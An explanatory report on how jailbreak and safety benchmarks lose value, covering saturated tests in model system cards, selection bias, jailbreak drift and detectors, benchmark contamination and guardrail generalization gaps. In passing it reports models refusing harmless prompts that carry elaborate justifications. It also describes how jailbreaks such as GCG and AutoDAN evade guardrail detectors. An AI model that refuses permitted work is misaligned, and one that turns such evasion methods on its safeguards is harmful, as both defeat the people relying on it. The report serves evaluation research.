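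The strongest model scored close to the maximum on the jailbreak test in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI named the test after StrongREJECT but built it by inserting known jailbreaks into requests from its own refusal test. GPT-5's reasoning model avoided unsafe output in 99.5% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the type of harm, compared with 98.5% to 99.5% for o3. The weaker gpt-5-main scored between 93.4% and 97.8%, so the test could still distinguish some models, but it left little room to measure further progress by the strongest one.

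A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still used the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI said it had built them around cases where its existing models did not yet respond well, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The jailbreak test had changed more, with attacks that now ran over several turns and used strategies from internal red teaming that adapt and escalate during the conversation. OpenAI reported the defence's worst-case success rate and described the results as directional because it was still revising the test.

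The later cards follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) both have a section called "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts", the heading OpenAI used for the Production Benchmarks in August. The September card lists a static jailbreak test as well as the multi-turn one, while the October card lists only the multi-turn test.

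A test built from a model's failures can make that model look worse than it is. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts with a probability of 5%. One run produces about 50 failures, and a test made from those 50 prompts gives that run a score of zero. If the same model is run on the test again, it will pass about 95% of it without having improved. Comparing a new model with the old one is therefore fair only if the tester reruns the old model. Even then, the prompts were selected for the old model's weaknesses and may miss those of the new one.

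Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a baseline test that recent models handled almost perfectly. Its 6,000 handwritten prompts were either harmful or harmless but on sensitive topics. Anthropic then automatically generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in total. To make these prompts harder, it rewrote the harmful ones so their intent was less explicit and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting.

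The table shows the share of harmful prompts to which each model gave a harmless response.

| Model | Baseline, seven languages | Baseline, English only | Higher difficulty, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |

Anthropic compared the first and last columns and found only marginal differences. Opus 4.6's failure rate more than doubled, from 0.36% to 0.82%, but stayed below 1%. However, the first column averages over seven languages, while the last column, the harder test, covers only English. Compared with the English baseline, Opus 4.6 did no worse on the supposedly harder prompts, and the gap between the best and worst models was 0.88 percentage points on both tests. The comparison isn't exact, because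 the baseline included questions about high-yield explosives and the harder test did not, but the less explicit wording seems to have added very little difficulty.

The new test was large enough to make Opus 4.5's lead of 0.10 points over Opus 4.6 statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers saw no meaningful difference in safety when they read the responses. A large enough test can produce statistically significant differences even when it is saturated, but they may be too small to matter.

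The harmless prompts worked better, at least on older models. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the harder ones and 0.09% of the baseline ones, while Haiku 4.5 refused 6.01% and 0.26%. The elaborate justifications apparently made the harder prompts look suspicious. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04%, so this part of the test was already saturated for the newest model when Anthropic published the test.

Anthropic has continued to run standard tests of this kind. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from early September, reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from three weeks later, reports that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence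 operations.

### Choosing the best score

Developers usually test a system more than once, comparing training runs, system prompts and filter settings, and they often keep the version with the lowest ASR. Some of that version's advantage is luck, even if nobody has looked at the test prompts.

Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a system, all with a true ASR of 10%, and tests each on 100 prompts. The standard deviation of a single result is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The best variant will therefore appear to have an ASR of about

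$$10\%-1.87\times3\%\approx4.4\%$$

An exact binomial calculation gives 4.8%, because the distribution of success counts this low is somewhat skewed. Either way, the developer would report less than half the true rate. On 100 fresh prompts, the same variant would score 10% on average.

The example assumes that the variants' errors are independent, which is unrealistic when they share a base model and are tested on the same prompts. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the expected drop is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.8, the best variant would appear to score about 7.5%. Larger test sets also reduce the drop. With 1,000 independent prompts and independent errors, the best of the 20 would appear to score 8.2%.

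The same selection can happen across a research field. If 20 groups each publish a defence tested on the same benchmark, readers will pay most attention to the one with the lowest ASR, and that ASR will be too low for the same reason.

In the example, the developer chose all 20 variants before seeing any results. The error can be much larger when each new variant depends on the scores of earlier ones, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. With *k* variants fixed in advance and *n* prompts, the largest error grows roughly as √(log *k*/*n*). With adaptive choices, it can grow as √(*k*/*n*) in the worst case. Going from 20 to 2,000 variants multiplies the first quantity by 1.6 and the second by 10.

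*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises an entrant's score on a machine learning competition leaderboard without improving accuracy. An entrant with no model submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. With 1,000 hidden answers and 100 random submissions, the vote would score about 57% on the leaderboard, but its accuracy on new questions would still be 50%. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than expected by chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. Similarly, a developer who keeps every small change that lowers the ASR on a fixed set of prompts can keep changes that helped only by chance.

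Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. This hides small accidental gains, so the entrant can't build on them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposed a more general method for protecting a holdout, a portion of the data reserved for checking results. The analyst can study the training data freely but can use the holdout only through an algorithm. In one version, the algorithm calculates the requested figure on both datasets. If the two figures are close, it returns the one from the training data, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The guarantee depends on how little information the analyst receives,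 because when a short record can describe all the answers, the analyst has few ways to fit a conclusion to the peculiarities of the holdout.

The protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The paper describes an alternative that returns only yes or no, with no estimate of how strong the result is.

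These methods suit private tests better because they need someone to control access to the test. Anyone can download AdvBench or HarmBench, run it as often as they like and see the result for every prompt, so no one can enforce a margin or a budget.

### Evidence from image classification

The best-known empirical check found much less damage than the theory allows. It used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose test images researchers had reused for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it.

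Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, the later gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that reuse explained little of the drop. Correlated errors may be part of the reason, since a model is less likely to score best by luck when the models being compared make similar mistakes.

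This is good evidence that heavy use doesn't always make a benchmark worthless, but there are several reasons to expect worse from attack sets. The original ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so its sampling error is a fraction of a point, compared with 3 points in the 100-prompt example. Image researchers also mostly chose between general methods, while a safety team can fix a failed prompt by training the model to refuse similar requests or by adding a filter rule. Such a fix may lower the ASR without helping against unfamiliar attacks.

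Safety testers also use the scores differently. A researcher can still tell which of two image classifiers is better after a drop of 12 points if it affects both equally. A developer who decides to release a model because its ASR is 1% needs that figure to be accurate, and ImageNet scores fell even on new images from nearly the same source. People who want harmful output also look for prompts that work, whereas photographs don't change in response to a classifier.

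### Attacks that change over time

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how well a detector performs as jailbreaks change. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted templates and voted on them. They found 76 usable templates in 188 archived snapshots of the site and drew ten at random for each day. They weighted some draws by total votes, to imitate novices, and others by recent gains in votes, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. This produced 3,000 prompts. Another 900 came from forum posts that they relabelled by hand. They paired templates that lacked a harmful request with a different request each time, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

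They then trained a detector, a small language model, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. These figures are for a setting at which the detector flagged one in 1,000 harmless prompts. At a setting where it flagged one in 100 harmless prompts, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month.

A fixed test set would have hidden this decline. Because the detector did not change, a test made from the earliest attacks would still have shown a miss rate of about 0.2% in December, when the miss rate on current attacks was 5.5%, more than 25 times as high. The detector still caught 94.5% of December's attacks, so most of what it had learned from the first month remained useful.

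Piet and colleagues recovered most of the loss by retraining the detector every week. They added each week's prompts to the training data and treated the detector's own labels for them as correct. In the last month, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at the strict setting. Over the whole period, it detected 99.7%, as well as a detector retrained on correct human labels, while the fixed detector caught 95.8%.

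Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, and it needed a long enough first training period. When that period was a week instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach the strict setting. At three false alarms per 1,000 harmless prompts, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 99.8% using human labels.

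Sudden changes were a much bigger problem. Piet and colleagues tested the continually retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. It caught only 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful responses. A second method, active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and checks whether the model gives several different kinds of harmful response. Because it tests what a jailbreak does rather than how it is worded, it doesn't depend on earlier examples of similar jailbreaks.

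The exact rate of drift may be unreliable, because more than three quarters of the jailbreaks come from just 76 templates, and the daily changes in their popularity come from a model of how users choose rather than records of use. Once a template had appeared, a detector retrained weekly could learn to recognise it, which probably made the task easier than it would be with more varied attacks. The dataset also covers only single messages with reusable templates. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, but attackers who do adapt generally succeed more often than tests on fixed sets suggest.

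### How well benchmarks guard against decay

Benchmark builders can take precautions against these problems, but few do. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on how well they protect users from wrong conclusions. They examined 26 benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark can fail, along with 196 precautions. One of BenchRisk's five scores, longevity, covers failures that develop over time.

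Each failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and precautions reduce one or both. For example, McGregor and colleagues give a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers can run a benchmark an unlimited number of times. Restricting access lowers the likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3. The risk therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), and the benchmark receives the difference, 0.56 points. They add up the points and convert the total to a scale from 0, where none of the known risk is removed, to 100, where all of it is.

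The median longevity score was 5.5. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less, and six scored 0, including TruthfulQA and BBQ, the two open safety datasets that developers used most in Röttger and colleagues' survey. Anthropic's 2022 collection of human attacks scored 5. Only two benchmarks scored above 28. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. Important parts of both are secret. AILuminate's judge is secret because a developer who had it could filter out every response it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score.

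The scores come from expert judgement about precautions and do not measure how fast any benchmark has lost value. When five team members scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, which is moderate agreement overall. Team members had also helped build three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, which scored highest, but also BBQ, which scored 0. McGregor and colleagues did compare longevity with how quickly models approached perfect scores. Models took longest to do so on ARC-AGI's private version, but McGregor and colleagues had suitable data for only seven benchmarks and considered that far too few to support a conclusion.

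A well-designed benchmark can still have a low longevity score. Conferences encourage academics who build benchmarks to publish their data, and keeping the data private would raise the score but make the benchmark harder to inspect.

### Old sets as regression tests

A saturated attack set can still serve as a regression test, much as software developers keep old tests to make sure that a new version hasn't broken something that used to work. Anthropic gives this reason for keeping its nearly saturated tests.

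A small saturated set can catch a serious failure but will usually miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model normally has an ASR of 0.5%, and its developer investigates whenever an update produces three or more successes on 100 independent prompts. If the true ASR hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs 1.4% of the time. If the update has raised it to 5%, the alarm goes off 88% of the time, but if it has only doubled to 1%, the alarm goes off just 8% of the time.

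Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's baseline test showed that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts with images and corrected it in later training. A familiar test can also reveal changes like the small decline that Anthropic found in Opus 5.5 on illegal substances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as having adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance", though the evidence doesn't show that an old test set revealed them.

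Testers can also use fixed sets to compare results across years. In August 2026, OpenAI warned readers not to compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets had changed. Testers can make that comparison with an old set only if the judge also stays the same, or if they rescore the old responses with the new judge.

Harder tests don't always detect regressions more reliably. In the same card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but that undesirable responses didn't increase when it tried the model with real users. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so they may have exposed a weakness that rarely matters in practice, or the trial with users may have been too short to detect the weakness. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after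 launch.

Old sets are therefore worth keeping, as long as developers treat a rise in ASR differently from an unchanged score. A clear rise is a reason to investigate, but an unchanged score is little evidence about attacks that the set doesn't contain. A set also becomes less useful as a regression test if the developer fixes every failure on it by training on the failed prompts. The model may then keep refusing those prompts even after an update has made it more willing to answer similar ones.

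## Public attack prompts in training data

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model on the test prompts it failed, but test prompts also get into training data by accident. A developer who gathers hundreds of thousands of examples from other people's datasets may not know how many will reappear in a later test. Both cases are contamination, and the effect on the score depends on how the prompts got in and what the model learned from them.

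### How test prompts get in

Public attack prompts most often enter training data through web crawls, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. Developers collect text from public websites at several stages of training, and many of those sites list benchmark prompts.

Public attacks enter training data more directly through safety tuning, where developers use them as training examples. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guardrail for Russian and English that they trained on 464,092 examples. Their sources include Anthropic's human attacks and WildGuardMix, another public safety dataset. They made 19,398 of the examples by placing harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, some of which came from the public red-teaming tools PyRIT and garak.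 Training on known attacks is sensible because a guardrail should block them, but it becomes a problem when the same attacks appear in the test.

Logged chats are a third source. People curious about a benchmark paste its prompts into a chatbot, and the conversations may later become training data. Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an open model family, found safety-test prompts in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They searched it for 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words or word pieces) that also occur in the test. Lambert doesn't give the size of the overlap.

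Synthetic training data can contain benchmark material in a form that is hard to recognise. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Tri-Guard, a guardrail that checks the plans of AI agents before they act. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite tasks from two agent-safety benchmarks and harmful goals from HarmBench and JailbreakBench as longer tasks that an agent could carry out with tools, producing 5,288 tasks. They tested Tri-Guard on other benchmarks, so this reuse doesn't directly undermine their results, but anyone who later runs HarmBench on Tri-Guard may be testing it on goals that were in its training data in another form.

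### Why attack prompts are unusually exposed

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) distinguishes leaks of questions alone from leaks of questions with their answers. This matters for maths, where a leaked question is of limited use without its solution. It makes little difference for attack prompts, because the right response is almost always to refuse. Anyone who finds the prompts can pair them with refusals automatically, without an expert to work out the answers.

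When a test contains only attacks, every prompt has the same correct answer, so a system can do well by learning what the collection looks like, even if it has memorized none of the individual prompts. Such tests include the 156 Russian requests that Oblakov and colleagues held back until their guardrail was finished, and seven of the 19 groups of benchmarks in their main comparison. Tests that mix safe and harmful prompts are less vulnerable to this because a model has to tell the two apart. Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset from Nvidia, has 905 safe and 1,059 harmful prompts in the version that Oblakov and colleagues used.

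A model trained to refuse these prompts is safer against them, but its score may hold only for familiar attacks. The line between familiar and new attacks is unclear, and Cheng and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to separate contamination from generalisation.

### How to search for overlap

The usual method is n-gram matching. The analyst cuts each test prompt and each training text into overlapping runs of *n* words, then calculates how much of the test prompt appears in the training text:

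$$C(t,d)=\frac{|G(t)\cap G(d)|}{|G(t)|}$$

Here *G*(*t*) is the set of runs in test prompt *t*, and *G*(*d*) is the set in training text *d*. This measure, called containment, is 1 if all of the prompt's runs occur in the training text. Unlike the similarity measure in *FUSE*, it doesn't fall when a short prompt is part of a long conversation. The analyst flags every prompt whose containment is above a chosen threshold.

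The choice of *n* matters a great deal for short prompts. A 12-word prompt has ten runs of three words, and changing one word in the middle removes three of them, so containment falls to 0.7. The same prompt has five runs of eight words, and the same change removes all five. Long runs therefore miss light rewording, but shortening them produces too many matches. Oblakov and colleagues first tried runs of four characters when they cleaned their training data, and the rule would have deleted 92% to 96% of the candidate examples. They switched to runs of three words, but a strict threshold still removed too many of the harmless Russian examples that they had matched by topic to harmful ones.

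They also checked that their final scan worked by putting test prompts back into the training data. Containment was 1.000 for full prompts and at least 0.70 for prompts with 20% cut. This shows that the scan finds copies and shortened copies, but not that it finds paraphrases.

Embedding search is better suited to paraphrases. The analyst finds the training texts whose embeddings are closest to that of each test prompt, and a person or another model decides whether the closest pairs ask for the same thing. Cheng and colleagues describe a version that uses GPT-4 for this decision. A translated prompt stays close to the original only if the embedding model handles both languages well. Long disguises are also a problem, since a ten-word goal hidden in a 300-word story may be closer to other stories than to the plain goal.

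Both methods require the training data, whereas membership inference needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. In one version, Min-K%, the analyst checks the tokens in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model may have trained on the text. Cheng and colleagues give three reasons why such tests do poorly on large language models: the training sets are enormous, models train on them for only a few passes, and the line between text in the data and text that merely resembles it is blurred. The method also tests for one exact wording, so it can easily miss a model that trained on a paraphrase or a translation.

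In safety tuning, developers often compute the training loss only on the model's responses, not on the prompts. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guardrail only on its one-word verdict and the marker that ends it, and Sun and colleagues also excluded the prompt. A model trained this way is not trained to predict the attack prompts, so the probabilities it assigns to them may be poor evidence of whether they were in its training data, even if they had a large effect on what it refuses.

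### What the audits found

Two of the teams published overlap counts for several test sets, and a third reported none. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, checked three sets of harmful prompts against a corpus of safety text they used for pretraining. Oblakov and colleagues scanned all 736,803 texts in their guardrail's training data. Sun and colleagues compared their training data with Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentHarm, two tests for AI agents.

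| Test set | Training data | Prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Lu and colleagues' safety text | 19.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Lu and colleagues' safety text | 1.5% |
| AdvBench | Lu and colleagues' safety text | 0.4% |
| Russian prompt injections | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 27.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 21.3% |
| S-Eval attacks | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 10.0% |
| ToxicChat | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 3.2% |
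| The same injections in English | HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.07% |
| ASB and AgentHarm | Tri-Guard | 0% |

BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions with answers, had 196 matches among 1,000 test prompts, 185 of them exact. This was to be expected because Lu and colleagues drew part of their safety text from BeaverTails. AdvBench had only 2 matches among 520 prompts, despite being one of the most reused attack sets. Overlap therefore has to be measured for each pair of test set and training set, and the low figure for AdvBench doesn't show that other developers' training data contains as few of its prompts.

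Deliberately removing test prompts from training data doesn't always work. Oblakov and colleagues listed Aegis 2.0 among the tests to remove, but 21.3% of its prompts still had a match in the training data afterwards. The stage that supplied most of their data had deleted only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long. The Russian injections were not on the list, and the repository they came from was one of the training sources.

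Translation can hide nearly all of the overlap between test and training data. The Russian and English tests are translations of the same 4,417 attacks. About 1,200 of them (27.1%) match something in the training data in Russian, but only about three (0.07%) match in English. Oblakov and colleagues warn against concluding from the low figure that the English prompts were new to the model, since their scan compares words within one language. The scan would also miss prompts they had altered with keyboard-layout swaps or inserted symbols, and 47,421 of their training examples were mechanically disguised in this way.

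Sun and colleagues conclude that Tri-Guard's results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. They checked for overlap using runs of 1 to 13 words or word pieces, and found some for short runs but none at lengths of 10 and 13. This makes copying of long passages unlikely. But the same check might well have found no long overlaps with HarmBench either, even though Tri-Guard trained on HarmBench goals, because GPT-5.4 had rewritten them first. The check also covered only the tasks and the descriptions of the agents' tools, and left out the stock phrases that deliver the injected instructions. Tri-Guard trained on injection templates from another public benchmark, so its training data may have resembled those phrases more closely than the tasks.

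Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that removing exact copies of test questions leaves paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic variants in place. All the n-gram figures above are therefore best read as lower limits.

### How much scores move after removal

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a share *c* of the attack prompts is contaminated and that the system resists every one of those, while its ASR on the others is what it would have been without contamination. Then

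$$\text{measured ASR}=\text{clean ASR}\times(1-c)$$

If the clean ASR is 10% and the contaminated share is 21.3%, as in Aegis 2.0, the measured ASR is 10% × 0.787, or 7.9%. With AdvBench's contaminated share of 2 in 520, it would be 9.96%. The Aegis 2.0 share covers both safe and harmful prompts, so the 7.9% only illustrates the formula.

In the model, the ASR on matched prompts falls to zero, the largest possible effect, and the ASR on the rest doesn't change. Even heavy overlap then lowers the overall ASR only modestly. An overlap of 21.3% could not turn a true ASR of 50% into a measured 10% unless training on the matched prompts also lowered the ASR on the unmatched ones.

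Oblakov and colleagues tested how much the matches affected the guardrail's scores by removing them from the tests and scoring it again. For Aegis 2.0 they used F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect F1 is 1. The guardrail's F1 was 0.8229 on all 1,964 prompts and 0.8230 after they removed the 199 exact matches. It was 0.809 under their strictest rule, which removed 394 prompts.

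Based on the published error rates, F1 would have fallen to about 0.80 after the first removal and 0.78 after the second if the guardrail had been right about every removed prompt and those prompts had the same mix of safe and harmful as the rest. The actual changes were much smaller, so the guardrail was apparently no better on exact copies of its training prompts than on other prompts. Training made only two passes through the data, which may have been too few for the guardrail to memorise individual examples, and some copies may have had a different label in their original source.

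The S-Eval result looks more like the simple model. S-Eval has about 10,000 attack prompts, and all the matches are in one category, where the public jailbreak wrappers appear word for word in the training data. The guardrail caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category. Its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 80.6% on the whole set and 78.4% without the category. Removing the category therefore raised the share that got through from 19.4% to 21.6%. About 90% of the prompts are outside the category, and 21.6% × 0.9 is 19.4%, as the simple model predicts.

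This agreement doesn't prove that contamination lowered the rate. The formula fits whenever a tenth of the attacks nearly always fail, for any reason, and attacks in standard wrappers may be easy to recognise even for a guardrail that never trained on them. Removing a whole category also changes what the test measures. Testing a guardrail known not to have trained on those wrappers would help distinguish contamination from easy recognition.

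After the removal, no F1 score changed by more than 0.017 on the other benchmarks with both safe and harmful prompts. The largest change was on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages labelled for toxicity, and a few scores improved.

The Russian injections had the greatest overlap, but removing the matched prompts changed recall by less than 0.001, because the guardrail had missed only four of the 4,417 attacks. Oblakov and colleagues rightly say that this stability doesn't settle whether the overlap inflated the score, since the guardrail keeps what it learned from the matched prompts. If training on 1,200 attacks from a repository helped it recognise the other 3,200, the score on those 3,200 is inflated too, and removing prompts from the test won't reveal it.

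HiveTraceGuard-Pro had a recall of 0.999 on the attacks in Russian and 0.88 on the English versions of the same attacks. On its own, this 12-point gap is weak evidence of contamination, because Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guardrail of the same size from another developer, had a larger gap, with a recall of 0.894 in Russian and 0.73 in English. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data also contains more Russian than English, which could explain part of its gap.

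### Controlled experiments

The cleanest test is to train similar models with and without the test data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* for MATH, a set of competition problems with written solutions. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set into the training text.

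Scores stayed close to those of the uncontaminated models with up to ten copies, but jumped at around 100. For the largest model, ten copies made up 0.2% of the training text and 100 copies about 2%. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even heavily contaminated models scored practically zero, the same as the uncontaminated ones, so the gains came from memorising the exact text. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination.

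The threshold of about 100 copies should not be applied to attack prompts, because learning to refuse an attack probably takes much less exposure. A model that has memorised a MATH problem must reproduce a long solution without error. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A refusal takes only a sentence or two, and almost the same wording works for every attack. Training on attack prompts may also help a model refuse reworded attacks, whereas these very small models had no mathematical ability for the leaked problems to build on.

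Lu and colleagues' experiment is closer to safety testing, though they designed it to study the order of training rather than contamination. They took a partly trained model with one billion parameters and finished its pretraining in several ways. One copy got 500 million tokens of the safety text that overlaps BeaverTails, and another got ordinary web text. Both copies then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same training on which of two answers people or models prefer.

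After fine-tuning, the copy with the safety text refused 88.2% of harmful prompts and the other copy refused 89.5%, so exposure to the prompts had not made the model refuse more. One likely reason is that the safety text contains unsafe draft answers, with criticism and revisions of them, as well as refusals. The benefit of the safety text appeared only after the preference training, which made both copies refuse less. With the overlapping prompts excluded, the refusal rate fell by 24.0 percentage points for the copy with the safety text and by 32.2 for the other, a difference of 8.2 points.

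On the full prompt sets, the difference was 9.1 points. Lu and colleagues don't present the two figures as a before-and-after comparison, and the 0.9-point gap between them is no larger than the standard deviation across their three training runs. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, where only 3 of 200 overlapped, the difference was 16.2 points. Copied test prompts therefore can't explain most of the effect, although general familiarity with harmful requests might.

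The timing of the safety text made a large difference. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on the safety text first and then on 500 million tokens of web text, its refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 12.7 points, compared with 2.6 when the safety text came last. When they added the same amount of safety text to a model already trained on about four trillion tokens, the advantage over web text shrank to about half a point. If larger models behave the same way, a few benchmark pages in an early web crawl matter much less than the same prompts in the final safety tuning.

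### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside the company can run these audits on a closed model. Leading models are compared on public tests, and Lambert writes that outsiders can't know which of these tests a developer trained on and which it held back. They can alter a test and see whether the score changes, but he notes that a large change doesn't prove contamination, since the model may just have learned a particular format.

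Other outside tests depend on the model having memorized exact wording. One method that Cheng and colleagues describe shows the model a test item among slightly altered copies and checks whether it consistently picks the original. If a model learned to refuse an attack without memorizing its text, it could fail to pick the original even though its score came from training on that attack.

Song and colleagues propose a test for whether a model has memorized a benchmark, using only the model's answers. In the control condition, one copy of the model passes on a question in full and another copy answers it. In the other condition, several copies each pass on a version with parts deleted, reworded or padded with irrelevant text. If the altered versions repeatedly lead to better answers than the full question, they suspect that the fragments have prompted the model to recall memorized benchmark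 material. Combining several rewordings could also improve answers without memorization, for example by clarifying an unclear question. They used 100 multiple-choice questions. The method would be hard to apply to attacks, since a few remaining alarming words may be enough to make a model refuse an altered request.

The published audits cover only part of the models' training data. Oblakov and colleagues built their guardrail on Qwen3-0.6B, and Sun and colleagues built theirs on Qwen3.5-9B, but neither team's scan includes the base model's training text. Tri-Guard was also trained on feedback from GPT-5.4, so it could have indirectly learned anything GPT-5.4 had absorbed from public attack sets. Withholding test prompts avoids some of these problems in future tests but can't show what existing models have already seen. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's weights are free to download, but its developers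 have kept the training data and their own test sets private, so nobody else can repeat their scan.

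## How scores change on unfamiliar attacks

Outsiders who can't inspect a system's training data can still compare its scores on published attacks and newly written ones. The generalization gap is the difference between a system's scores on familiar and unfamiliar attack data. A guardrail that catches 90% of the attacks in public datasets and 60% of new ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

A system may score lower on new prompts than on public ones for at least four reasons. It may have memorized individual public prompts, or it may have learned a dataset shortcut, which is a feature such as formatting that predicts a prompt's label by revealing which dataset the prompt comes from. Both inflate the public score. The new prompts may also be harder, so that a system with no exposure to either set would do worse on them too, or they may belong to a different task from the one the developer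 built the system for. The largest published gaps are also the hardest to attribute to one of these causes.

### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public sources, including JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most of them placed a request in a professional setting such as academic research or a corporate security review. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, dropping 6.5 points from 56.2%.

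These accuracy figures count both the harmful prompts that a guardrail flags and the harmless prompts that it allows, and the share of harmless prompts differs between the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allows almost everything will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it flags the same share of harmful prompts in both.

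Young also reports each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate the gap on harmful prompts alone. The estimates below assume that each guardrail did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on other harmless prompts. If a guardrail got all ten wrong, its gap would be at most about eight points smaller. Young published gaps for only nine of the ten guardrails.

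| Guardrail | Public harmful prompts caught (estimate) | New harmful prompts caught (estimate) | Gap in points (estimate) | Published gap, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 30% | 61 | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 84% | 38% | 46 | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 83% | 44% | 39 | 37.9 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 49% | 19% | 30 | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49% | 23% | 26 | 38.6 |
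| ShieldGemma-9B | 34% | 25% | 9 | 27.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59% | 50% | 9 | 9.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 22% | 19% | 3 | 26.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50% | 48% | 2 | 6.5 |

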